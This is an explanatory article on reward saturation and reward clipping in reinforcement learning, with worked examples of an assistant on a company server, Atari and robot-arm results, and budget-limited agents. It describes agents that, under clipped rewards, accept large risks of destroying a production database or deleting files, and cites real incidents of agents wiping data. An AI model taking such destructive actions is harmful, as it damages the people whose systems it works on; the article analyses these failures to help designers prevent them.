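# Reward saturation: when training gives bad and catastrophic outcomes the same signal

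## What is reward saturation, and what does it hide?

Reward saturation occurs in reinforcement learning when the training signal stops changing even though the outcome keeps getting worse, or keeps getting better. Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The algorithm has no other information about how bad a failure was, so if a failed search and a destroyed database both score −1, it treats them as equally bad.

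AI agents now work on live computers, where failures differ enormously in severity. Severity here means how much harm the system's designers would judge an outcome to do. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that the coding tool Cursor had wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased a finished season. These accidents show that severe failures happen in practice, but they are not evidence about anyone's reward function, because they can have many other causes, such as careless permissions.

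### The basic terms

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and here it is always a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onward, often discounted so that later rewards count for less. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language model training usually treats a whole answer as one action and drops the discount, so the reward and the return are the same number.

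The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it turned out than the policy's average result in that situation. Policy-gradient algorithms find the change to the network's parameters that would make the action more likely, then multiply that change by the advantage. The sign of the advantage therefore determines whether the action becomes more or less probable, and its size determines how much the change is scaled.

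Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much the policy changes with each batch of experience. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others. A reward model is a neural network trained on human or AI judgments to give any output a numerical score.

### An assistant with access to a server

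Suppose an assistant is given a task on a company's server. It can finish the task (+1), fail harmlessly (−1), delete a user's file (−10) or destroy the production database (−1000). Early in training, it finishes the task 70% of the time, and each of the three failures happens 10% of the time. Its average reward is 0.7 − 0.1 − 1 − 100 = −100.4, and the advantage of each outcome is its reward minus that average.

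If the reward has a floor of −1, every outcome worse than −1 also receives −1, and the average rises to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

| Outcome | Reward | Advantage | Reward with floor | Advantage with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the task | +1 | +101.4 | +1 | +0.6 |
| Fails harmlessly | −1 | +99.4 | −1 | −1.4 |
| Deletes a user's file | −10 | +90.4 | −1 | −1.4 |
| Destroys the database | −1000 | −899.6 | −1 | −1.4 |

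With the floor, the last three rows are identical. The columns without the floor also have a problem. There, deleting a file has an advantage of +90.4 because the database outcome lowers the average so much, and the first updates teach the assistant little except to leave the database alone. Engineers clip rewards, replacing any number outside a set range with the nearest end of the range, partly to avoid such lopsided updates.

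Even with the floor, success still earns more reward than failure, so the floor does no harm to an assistant that can always finish the task safely. It causes problems when some failure is unavoidable and the assistant has to choose which, or when the route most likely to succeed carries a small chance of disaster.

### The gradient between two actions

The smallest case that shows the effect has two actions. The policy takes action 1 with probability p1 and action 2 with probability p2 = 1 − p1, and a single parameter θ sets the odds through the usual S-shaped curve, p1 = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The average reward is

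J = p1 × r1 + p2 × r2.

When θ rises by a small amount, p1 rises by p1 × p2 times that amount and p2 falls by the same. The gradient, meaning the rate at which the average reward changes with θ, is therefore

dJ/dθ = p1 × p2 × (r1 − r2).

The rewards enter the formula only through their difference. Suppose action 1 deletes the file (reward −10), action 2 destroys the database (reward −1000), and each has probability 0.5. The gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−10 + 1000) = 247.5, which pushes the model strongly toward the lesser harm. After clipping at −1, both rewards are −1 and the gradient is 0.25 × (−1 + 1) = 0. Because it is exactly zero, a longer run, a higher learning rate or a larger batch would still produce no push toward the lesser harm.

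Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a related result for language models in general. Reward variance is the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the mean reward, taken over the answers the policy currently gives. For two actions it equals p1 × p2 × (r1 − r2)². They showed that policy-gradient training needs time at least proportional to this variance to the power −1/3 to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, so a thousandfold cut in variance raises the minimum time tenfold. The bound holds even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the result under ordinary sampling.

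A small gap between two rewards therefore makes learning to tell the outcomes apart take longer, though a larger multiplier can make up for it. If the two rewards are equal, the minimum learning time is infinite.

### Which changes to a reward are harmless

A reward can be bounded without being saturated. If every reward in the server example is divided by 1000, they all fit between −1 and +1, yet the assistant should still prefer the same policies. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves this using only the fact that averages are linear. If every return G becomes a × G + b, with a positive, every policy's average changes in the same way, so their order stays the same. Scaling preserves relative severity but greatly weakens the signal for ordinary success. The rewards +1 and −1 become +0.001 and −0.001, so at even odds the gradient between finishing the task and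 failing harmlessly drops from 0.5 to 0.0005.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best if episodes vary in length, because longer episodes collect more of it. Suppose the assistant needs ten steps to finish the task but can give up after one, with a final reward of +1 for finishing and −1 for giving up. If we add −0.5 to each step, perhaps to encourage speed, finishing earns 1 − 5 = −4 and giving up earns −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, so giving up becomes the better policy. This doesn't happen when a whole answer counts as a single action, because every episode then has the same length.

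Potential-based shaping is one other family of safe changes. The designer assigns each state a measure of progress, called a potential, and rewards the agent for changes in it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng and colleagues. Among changes that depend only on the transition from one state to the next, only this form and positive rescaling with a constant shift are guaranteed to preserve the best policies in every environment. Early endings need care here as well, and the standard precaution is to set the potential to zero at every final state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) connects the two families by showing that shaping with the same potential at every starting state, combined with rescaling, multiplies the return by one constant and adds another.

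Clipping belongs to neither family. It erases the 990-point difference between a policy that always deletes the file and one that always destroys the database. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues wrote in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that clipping "radically changes the agent objective". Their example uses positive rewards. If every non-zero reward is larger than one, clipping at one makes the agent maximize how often it gets a reward, regardless of the reward's size. They noted that this can be a good proxy for the real goal in some tasks but produces inferior policies in others.

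### Tied rewards, clipped samples and capped steps

Severity can go missing at several points between the outcome and the update, and the damage depends on where.

Saturation is worst when it occurs in the reward function itself, which then gives outcomes of different severity the same number. This happens in current training set-ups. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-billion-parameter language model to write interactive web applications. An application with errors in its source code gets a reward of 0, one that fails when it runs gets 0.1, and one that runs gets 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − P), where P adds up penalties that grow with the severity of each fault. A cap keeps P just below 1 so that every application that runs scores higher than every one that does not. Once the penalties reach the cap, further faults don't lower the reward, so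 penalties adding up to 1.2 and to 3.0 result in the same reward.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives a smaller example, a math problem whose reward cannot fall below 0. An answer loses 0.5 if it omits the required answer box and 0.3 if it goes in circles without reaching the right result. An answer with 0.4 of partial credit and no box already scores 0, so also going in circles does not lower its reward.

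Neither tie does much harm, because each is between poor work and slightly poorer work. But the scores would also tie if the faults beyond the cap were deleted files. Training cannot break such a tie, however long it runs. Which of the tied failures the trained policy commits will depend on its habits before training, on chance, and on what it learned in other situations.

Training can also lose information about severity that the reward function recorded correctly, if the algorithm clips each sample's reward before averaging. Suppose the assistant knows a shortcut that finishes the task 99 times in 100, for a reward of +1, and destroys the database once, for a reward of −1000. The shortcut's average reward is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, far worse than failing harmlessly every time. If the algorithm clips each reward at −1 first, the average becomes 0.99 − 0.01 = +0.98, and training pushes toward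 the shortcut. More data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Averaging first and clipping afterwards would have given −1, which is too mild but still negative.

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this effect in a working system. The system tracks which conditions of a task an agent has met and rewards progress, in the manner of potential-based shaping, but it limits the reward on any one turn to between −0.3 and +0.3. When an agent breaks a condition on which others depend, the limit reduces the large loss to −0.3. The agent can then repair the damage in several smaller steps and receive the full reward for each. In a chain of three conditions, an agent that breaks and then repairs the first gains a net reward of 0.3, although the task is back where it started. The distortion was rare, because the limit took effect on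 only 0.4% to 5.2% of turns in simulated shopping, household tasks and mathematics.

The algorithm loses the least information when it averages the full rewards and then caps only the size of the resulting step. A gradient of 247.5 capped at 1 still points away from the database. The policy moves less on each update, so it needs more updates.

*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) shows how severe the slowdown can be, using agents that defend computer networks. Adding a constant to every reward badly disrupted PPO, even though in theory it left the best policy unchanged. The software put a single cap on the combined size of the updates to the policy and to the value function, which predicts future return. The added constant produced large prediction errors, so the value function's update took up nearly all of the capped total and the policy hardly learned. The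 researchers then gave the policy and the value function separate networks and separate caps, and did some further tuning.

The capped step reliably points away from the shortcut only if the batch average includes the disasters. If a batch contains 1000 tries of the shortcut, about ten destroy a database, and the step points away from the shortcut. If a batch contains only ten tries, roughly nine batches out of ten include no disaster, and each of those pushes the policy toward the shortcut. The remaining batch pushes it away, but the cap shrinks that push to about the same size as each of the others. Over many batches the policy therefore drifts toward the shortcut, as it does when the algorithm clips single samples.

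### Saturation at the top

Recent work on language models more often uses the term in a second sense. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, call a group of answers reward-saturated when all of them earn the maximum reward. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so it learns almost nothing from such a group. They note that the same happens when every answer is wrong.

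The researchers trained two small models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, only on mathematics problems that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts. Ordinary GRPO raised the average score across eight benchmarks from 28.15 to 28.93 for the smaller model and from 35.76 to 38.74 for the larger. When they had the model write deliberately wrong solutions and put two of them into each group of eight, the scores reached 31.53 and 41.22.

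In both cases, two outcomes get the same reward, but here that hides how good a correct answer is and wastes training data. The remedy, mixing failures into a group of successes, restores the contrast between right and wrong. It would not help in the server example, because a deleted file and a destroyed database would still get the same score.

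## Why are rewards clipped, and when does clipping help?

Clipping spread through deep reinforcement learning through work on Atari video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play seven games from screen pixels. The researchers wanted to use one network design and one set of training settings for every game, but the games keep score on very different scales. During training, they replaced every gain in score with +1 and every loss with −1, and left zeros alone, so that one learning rate could work for all the games. They tested the agent on the real scores. They acknowledged that the agent "cannot differentiate between rewards of different magnitude", but it outscored earlier methods on six of the seven games.

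A 2015 version of DQN clipped both rewards and prediction errors to between −1 and 1 (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*). Clipping doesn't change the rewards in Pong, where every point is already +1 or −1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1600 points and a pellet is worth far fewer, but clipping makes both rewards +1.

### Why larger rewards make larger updates

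DQN's network predicts the discounted return that will follow each available action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction. After each move, the algorithm computes a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the best next action. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the prediction and the target. If every reward is ten times larger, the targets and errors eventually become ten times larger too.

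A single-layer network could cope with rewards ten times larger, because its weights would also have to end up ten times larger and the bigger steps would suit the longer distance. But in the lower layers of a deep network, the size of an update depends on the error multiplied by the weights above, and both grow with the rewards. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that each doubling of the targets therefore quadruples the updates to the lower layers.

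Even a network with two weights can show the damage. Its prediction is w × θ, where w is the upper weight, which is held fixed, and θ is the lower one. Each update moves θ by the learning rate, here 0.1, times the error times w.

- In a game where the target is 1, let w = 1 and θ = 0.9. The prediction is 0.9, which is 0.1 too low, so θ rises by 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01. The prediction improves to 0.91.
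- In a game where the target is 10, let w = 10 and θ = 0.9. The prediction is 9, which is 1 too low, so θ rises by 0.1 × 1 × 10 = 1. The prediction jumps to 19, and the next update sends it to −71.

A learning rate of 0.001 would make training stable on the second game, but the agent would learn the first game a hundred times more slowly. Clipping avoids this trade-off because it limits the targets before training begins. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted sum of rewards between −1 and 1 always stays between −100 and 100, because 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

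### Pop-Art: rescaling the targets instead

Van Hasselt and colleagues developed Pop-Art to keep updates at a similar size without hiding the size of the rewards. It tracks the running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets. The network learns to predict the normalized target (Y − μ)/σ, and multiplying its output by σ and adding μ converts the prediction back into points.

On its own, this would create a new problem. Every change to μ or σ would alter the converted predictions for every situation, including those that were already correct. Pop-Art cancels the change by adjusting the last layer at the same moment. If that layer has weights w and bias b, and the new statistics are μ′ and σ′, the new values are

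w′ = (σ/σ′) × w and b′ = (σ × b + μ − μ′)/σ′.

Suppose μ moves from 0 to 5 and σ from 1 to 10. An output of 2, which stood for 2 points, becomes (2 − 5)/10 = −0.3. The new output still stands for 2 points, because 10 × (−0.3) + 5 = 2.

Pop-Art was first tested on a task with rare, extreme targets. A small network had to convert binary codes into integers between 0 and 1023, but every thousandth example had a target of 65,535. Ordinary training worked best with a low learning rate, which limited the damage from each extreme example but meant the network learned almost nothing between them. Pop-Art worked best with a learning rate ten times higher and made much smaller errors.

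Pop-Art updates μ and σ before it updates the network, which limits how large a normalized target can be. If each new target has a weight of 0.0001 in the running statistics, the limit is about 100. Starting from μ = 0 and σ = 1, a target of −1000 normalizes to −99.5 and a target of −1,000,000 to −100.0, so two disasters of very different sizes cause almost the same first update. σ still rises to about 10 in the first case and 10,000 in the second, and the network can still learn different predictions on the original point scale. But until σ falls again, a one-point difference in ordinary play shrinks to 0.1 or 0.0001 on the normalized scale.

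### What changed when large rewards became visible

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a refined version of DQN on 57 Atari games with clipping, with Pop-Art instead, and with neither. For each game they recorded the median size of the gradient during training. Across 95% of the games, these medians spanned less than two orders of magnitude with Pop-Art, almost four with clipping and more than six with neither. With neither, any single learning rate was far too high for some games or far too low for others. Clipping leaves a wide spread because it limits the size of each reward but not how often rewards arrive.

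Pop-Art did slightly better than clipping overall, matching or beating the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games. But the results for individual games changed drastically, some for the better and some for the worse.

| Game | Score with clipping | Score with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 5409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2711 | 4964 |
| Time Pilot | 8339 | 4870 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 |

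In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent had no reason to favour ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent, which learned from the true rewards, hunted ghosts. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that scored more in the long run. The researchers attribute the lower Pop-Art score partly to short-sightedness, because the discount factor made both agents ignore rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away.

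### One network for 57 games

Controlling the size of updates matters most when a single network has to learn many tasks, because the tasks with the largest returns otherwise dominate its training. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one network to play all 57 games. They compared IMPALA, a system in which many copies of the agent gather experience in parallel, with a version that kept separate Pop-Art statistics for each game. The scores below are medians across the games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score.

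| Agent | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Without clipping or Pop-Art, the network learned nothing on at least half of the games. With Pop-Art, removing the clipping made little difference. The extra value predictions for each game did not explain the gain, since a version with them but without the rescaling did slightly worse than plain IMPALA. The network needed updates of comparable size, which either clipping or Pop-Art can provide.

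Clipping has still been hard to beat on Atari. Hessel and colleagues (2019) trained a separate agent for each game and found that clipping performed significantly better than Pop-Art overall, although Pop-Art did clearly better on some games, including Centipede. They suggested that maximizing the frequency of rewards is a good strategy in many Atari games. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) found a similar result for PPO in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*. Without clipping, a set of stabilizing techniques recovered most of the performance that clipping gave. The most useful of these techniques compresses large values.

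Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, also found that clipping had the best overall Atari results in their main comparison. Their own method divides every prediction error by a single number σ, so it preserves the relative size of the errors. They calculate it from all the agent's past experience:

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) × mean(G²).

R is the reward, G is the return, and γ is the discount factor, which varies because it drops to zero when an episode ends. The scaling helped greatly when one network had to learn ten predictions at once, but made no meaningful difference compared with raw rewards when the network had only one to learn.

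The researchers attributed this mainly to Adam, a widely used optimizer that divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. Adam therefore does part of what engineers introduced clipping to do. It may not fully replace clipping, since the 2019 agent of Hessel and colleagues used a similar optimizer and still performed very poorly on raw rewards.

### Atari games contain few disasters

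Atari games rarely take away many points at once, so clipping in them mostly removes information about how good a success was, and these results tell us little about severe failures. The random-play scores that van Hasselt and colleagues list offer rough support for this. Only 8 of the 57 games average below zero, and seven of those eight average above −230. A positive total can hide individual losses, but if large losses were common, an agent pressing buttons at random should run into them.

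Skiing is the exception among the eight. Random play scores −17,098 and a human −4337. The clipped agent scored −9022, and the Pop-Art agent, which saw the true penalties, did worse at −13,585. But Skiing's large penalties arrive at every step, as Schaul and colleagues point out, so the game does not test how an agent handles a rare disaster. They count Skiing among the games that clipping makes impossible to solve. Their own agent, trained on the real penalties, passed human level after about 2 billion frames when they started its value function at the average return instead of near zero.

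Schaul and colleagues describe one rare, enormous loss, which is accidental. The score counter in Asterix has six digits and resets when it reaches 1,000,000, giving the agent a reward of about −1,000,000. The best policy is to stop scoring just before the reset. Clipping reduces the loss to 1, which a single further reward makes up for, so a clipped agent has almost no reason to stop. Pop-Art instead reacts too strongly to the loss, because its statistics follow recent targets. In the experiments with ten predictions, these statistics jumped after such losses and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed. Return-based scaling, which uses statistics from the whole of training, remained stable.

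### A robot arm that learns better with a capped penalty

The best recent evidence in favour of clipping concerns penalties. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, used PPO to train simulated robots to reach a target position and stay there. One was the Franka arm, which has seven joints. Its reward at each moment was

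1 − 3 tanh(d/0.8) − 3e − β × v²,

where d is the distance from the hand to its target, e measures how far the joints are from their target angles, and v² is the sum of the squared joint speeds. The number β sets the weight of the speed penalty. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the distance term cannot exceed 3, but the speed penalty has no such limit.

The researchers set β to 1 and compared the full penalty with one that stopped growing once v² reached 4, leaving the rest of the reward unclipped. With the cap, the speed term saturates, so a motion with v² = 4 incurs the same penalty as one with v² = 400. The table gives the longest unbroken time that each robot held its target, averaged over test runs, and the mean squared error of the critic, or value function. The Pendubot is a two-link pendulum that has to swing up and balance.

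| Speed penalty | Franka: time at target | Franka: critic's error | Pendubot: time at target | Pendubot: critic's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.008 s | 1090 | 0.018 s | 26,500,000 |
| Capped | 9.46 s | 149 | 5.72 s | 1040 |
| None | 14.58 s | 0.495 | 6.87 s | 320 |

These figures come from one training run per condition, but runs with five random seeds showed the same pattern. The single run may exaggerate the collapse. Averaged over five runs, the Franka arm held its target for 1.46 seconds at the heaviest uncapped penalty tested, about a tenth as long as with no penalty.

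The full penalty harmed training through its effect on the critic. If the critic's prediction is off by 1 on 999 samples in a batch and by 1000 on one more, in which the robot moved very fast, that one sample accounts for 99.9% of the total squared error (1,000,000 out of 1,000,999). Each sample's effect on the critic's update is proportional to its error, so the fast sample has about as much effect as all the others together. If capping the penalty reduces that sample's error to 10, its share of the squared error falls to about 9%.

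The Pendubot's returns were even more lopsided. With the full penalty, the average return that the critic had to predict was −928, but the most negative return in a batch was typically about −3 million. The cap reduced that extreme to −1150. Poor predictions from the critic lead to poor policy updates, because PPO calculates advantages by comparing returns with those predictions.

So saturation can rescue training that would otherwise fail, but both robots did even better with no speed penalty. Zhang and colleagues explain that the robot already learns to brake from the position terms, because overshooting its target earns it less in the moments that follow. The cap removed information about speed that the robot could get from the rest of the reward. The speed penalty was also never a measure of harm, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to the destroyed database.

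Another of their experiments comes closer to that situation. They changed the Franka arm's reward to specify only the hand's position and orientation. A seven-joint arm can keep its hand still while its other joints move, and the new position terms did not discourage that motion. Without a speed penalty, the arm met the speed requirement only 8.8% of the time, compared with 75.9% under the original reward. Adding an uncapped penalty with a weight of only 0.001 fixed the problem, and the arm then held its target for 15.13 seconds. The penalty carried information that the robot could not get elsewhere, and reducing its weight a thousandfold allowed stable training while still penalizing different speeds differently.

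### When clipping costs little

Clipping puts a known limit on the training targets, so engineers can reuse the same settings across tasks, and it stops a few extreme samples from dominating the critic's training. Engineers also bound reward model scores to limit how much a policy can gain by exploiting the model's errors. Both uses require little knowledge of the task and no extra components.

How much harm clipping does depends on whether the agent needs to distinguish between outcomes beyond the limit. In Pong it never does, because no reward lies outside the range. In many other Atari games, the number of rewards is a good enough guide to the score. The Franka arm could use its position to learn to brake. The assistant with server access has no such substitute, because nothing else in its reward distinguishes a deleted file from a destroyed database.

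Longer episodes could discourage catastrophic outcomes more than bad ones, even with clipped penalties. Suppose an assistant had a hundred tasks to do on the same server, each worth +1, and destroying a database ended the episode while deleting a file did not. Destroying the database at the start would then forfeit up to 100 points of later reward. Atari agents learn to avoid fatal mistakes in a similar way, because losing a life can take away the chance to score more. Language model training that treats a whole answer as one action removes this protection, because there are no later rewards to lose.

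## What does an agent choose when large losses are cut off?

Clipping did little harm in Atari because the games contain few disasters. An idealized agent helps show the harm it can do where disasters are possible. This agent knows every probability and always picks the action with the highest average clipped reward. Trained agents only approximate this behavior, but training pushes them toward it.

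### The break-even risk

Suppose a safe action always pays s. A risky action pays g if it goes well, but with probability p it goes badly and costs L. The average reward of the risky action is

(1 − p) × g − p × L = g − p × (g + L).

The agent should refuse the risk when this average is below s, which happens once

p > (g − s)/(g + L).

A floor at −c replaces L with c whenever L exceeds c. This shrinks the denominator, so the agent accepts more risk. On the company server, let g = 1 for finishing the task, s = 0 for declining it and L = 1000 for destroying the database. Without a floor, the agent refuses any risk above 1/1001, or about 0.1%. A floor at −10 raises the limit to 1/11, or about 9%, and a floor at −1 raises it to 1/2. With the floor at −1, an agent that takes a 49% risk earns an average of +0.02 in clipped reward and −489.49 in true reward.

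The limit also depends on what the agent could earn safely.

| Safe alternative | Limit with no floor | Floor at −10 | Floor at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish by a slower route (+0.9) | 0.01% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Decline the task (0) | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| Try and fail harmlessly (−1) | 0.2% | 18% | 100% |

In every row, the floor at −1 makes the acceptable risk about 500 times larger. The worst case is the bottom-right cell, where failing harmlessly already earns the lowest possible reward. Destroying the database can't lower the reward any further, so the agent will risk it for any chance of success. Even when there is a good safe route, an agent that accepts risks of just under 5% to save a little time will destroy about five databases in every hundred tasks.

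The floor also changes how the agent ranks two risky actions. Suppose one route to finishing the task deletes a user's file 20% of the time (−10), and another destroys the database 10% of the time (−1000). Without a floor, their average rewards are 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 and 0.9 − 100 = −99.1. With a floor at −1, they become 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the agent picks the route that might destroy the database. It minimizes how often it fails, regardless of how severe the failures are.

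### When every option fails

Sometimes no action avoids failure. Suppose the server's disk is full and the assistant can make room only by deleting the user's file or the database. Finding the file takes 30 seconds, and dropping the database takes one. The designers have also added a penalty of 0.001 per second to discourage delay.

With the true penalties, deleting the file earns −10.03 and destroying the database earns −1000.001. If the designers limit the harm penalty to −1 but leave the time penalty unchanged, the totals become −1.03 and −1.001, so the agent destroys the database to save 29 seconds. Any other side reward, such as a bonus for short answers or for using few tools, would decide the choice in the same way.

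A perfect optimizer would choose the higher-scoring option whether the gap was 0.029 or 990. In training, a gap of 0.029 is a weak signal, so a short run might not change the policy noticeably, but a long one would move it the wrong way.

### An agent that can lose only what it has

Losses can also be cut off without anyone clipping the reward. Under limited liability, a company's shareholders can lose no more than they invested. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) showed that an AI agent can be in the same position. Its model generalizes the one in *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022), in which an agent chooses repeatedly among gambles and must stop once its budget is gone.

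The agent starts each round with a budget b. Its action produces a reward R, which is added to the budget, but the budget cannot fall below zero. The reward the agent actually experiences is therefore

max(−b, R),

which is ordinary clipping with a floor that moves with the budget. At zero the process stops, and the agent earns nothing more.

Their main example is an assistant that tries to keep a user satisfied. The budget is the satisfaction built up so far, and the user leaves if it runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme, deeply detailed one. The last column of the table assumes one remaining round and a budget of 10.

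| Action | Possible outcomes | True average | Average with at most 10 to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always neutral (+1) | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied (+10), 10% dissatisfied (−20) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% satisfied (+10), 5% very dissatisfied (−100) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best on the true rewards. With a budget of only 10, the agent loses the same amount from either bad outcome, so it chooses the extreme answer, which goes wrong half as often and averages 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. The agent would choose the extreme answer at any budget below 50. At 50, the extreme answer averages 9.5 − 2.5 = 7, which ties with the moderate one.

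The person who deployed the assistant bears the full loss, because a very disruptive answer can do damage that outlasts the conversation. For that person, the extreme answer is still worth only 4.5.

### The pull toward survival

An agent that runs out of budget with rounds remaining also loses every reward it could have earned later. Jarne Ornia and colleagues split the value of an action into two parts. The first is the average clipped reward in the current round, which favours gambles. The second is the average value of the remaining rounds, counting only outcomes that leave some budget, and it favours caution.

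The agent's choice depends on its budget and how many rounds remain. An agent with a large enough budget never reaches the floor and chooses the action with the highest true average reward. An agent with a small budget gambles if few rounds remain, but if many remain, it protects its budget, even if that means choosing actions with a lower average reward.

A coin game shows how cutting off losses can change the best choice. The player starts with $1. A silver coin always pays $1, and a golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The golden coin's average payoff is zero, so silver would always be better if losses counted in full. But a player with $1 can lose only $1. With three rounds to play, the best plan is to flip the golden coin first, which leaves the player with $6.875 on average, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds, starting with silver is better,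 at $11 compared with $10 for starting with gold.

The researchers also tested five language models on this game. In the three-round version, the reasoning models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all chose the golden coin when told to think for as long as they needed, but chose silver when told to think as little as possible. The two models without reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also chose silver. In the ten-round version, all five models chose silver.

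This is weak evidence about how AI agents behave in general, and the researchers present it only as an illustration. The prompt stated the rule that ends the game and told the models to maximize expected returns, so the models were solving an explicit puzzle. Their reasoning was also uneven. In its ten-round calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the full $10 loss in the last round, so it reached the right choice without accounting for the limit on losses.

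When language model training treats a whole answer as one action, there is only one round, so only the incentive to gamble remains.

### Why a larger penalty has no effect

Increasing the penalty for the worst outcome doesn't fix the assistant's problem, because any loss beyond the budget counts as a loss of the budget. If the agent has 10 to lose, it loses 10 when a user is very dissatisfied, whether the designer assigns that outcome −100 or −100,000. A fixed floor has the same effect.

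Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding a safe alternative instead. They prove that a designer can steer the agent away from a bad outcome if some other action leads to entirely different outcomes. Asking for more detail is such an action, because it always leaves the user neutral and the extreme answer never does. In the one-round example, raising the reward for a neutral user from 1 to anything above 9 makes the agent ask.

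But this remedy goes too far, because the agent no longer chooses the moderate answer, which was the best one for the person. That choice is hard to restore because the moderate and extreme answers share the same good outcome, a satisfied user. Increasing the reward for that outcome favors the extreme answer, which satisfies the user more often. If the reward for a satisfied user stays at 10, the agent will choose the moderate answer only if the designer also rewards the agent for leaving the user dissatisfied.

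They also propose having the agent plan further ahead. In the assistant example, an agent with a low budget stopped choosing the extreme answer only when it planned somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds ahead. Roughly, this is because the safe way to build up the budget is slow. Starting from a budget of 1, the agent can safely reach 21 by asking for detail 20 times, but each of those rounds earns about 6 less than a moderate answer, a total loss of about 120. Two extreme answers reach the same budget, but each has a 5% risk of ending the conversation. If 100 rounds remain, worth about 7 each, the two risks carry a combined expected loss of about 70, so the extreme answers are better. If 200 remain, the expected loss is about 140, so asking is better.

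The model assumes an agent that knows all the probabilities and depends on one resource. Its main lesson holds without those assumptions. Once a loss is beyond the cut-off, only changes to the other options can alter the agent's choice.

### When ending the episode is a bargain

The end of an episode deters the agent only if the remaining steps would have brought rewards. If each remaining step carries a penalty, the agent avoids those penalties when the episode ends.

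Suppose an agent has 100 steps left and receives a reward of −1 for each, while crashing gives −10 and ends the episode. Carrying on gives a total of −100, so the agent scores higher by crashing. This remains true until the crash penalty exceeds 100, or about 63 if the agent discounts each later step by a further 1%. Clipping each reward to a minimum of −1 leaves the step penalty unchanged but reduces a crash penalty of 1000 to 1, so the agent scores higher by crashing whenever two or more steps remain.

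Ending early can be the better choice because the return counts everything afterwards as zero. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved this for an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If all its rewards are zero or positive, the agent avoids any action certain to end its existence immediately, provided another action has a higher expected return. If all its rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0 can therefore reverse its behaviour.

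The same problem arises in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert and a neural network rewards each action according to how expert-like it judges the action to be. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out that common reward formulas have a hidden bias that helps in some tasks and hurts in others. One formula takes the logarithm of a probability, so the reward is never positive and the agent learns to end episodes early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias, and calls the opposite tendency, under positive rewards, survival bias. It adds that when only some of a task's possible endings complete it, an agent may fail to learn which ones do.

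The bias is easy to miss because it raises scores on any task where ending early is the right choice. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for it with a pair of environments. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other, so an algorithm that always favours early endings does badly when rewards are +1 and well when they are −1.

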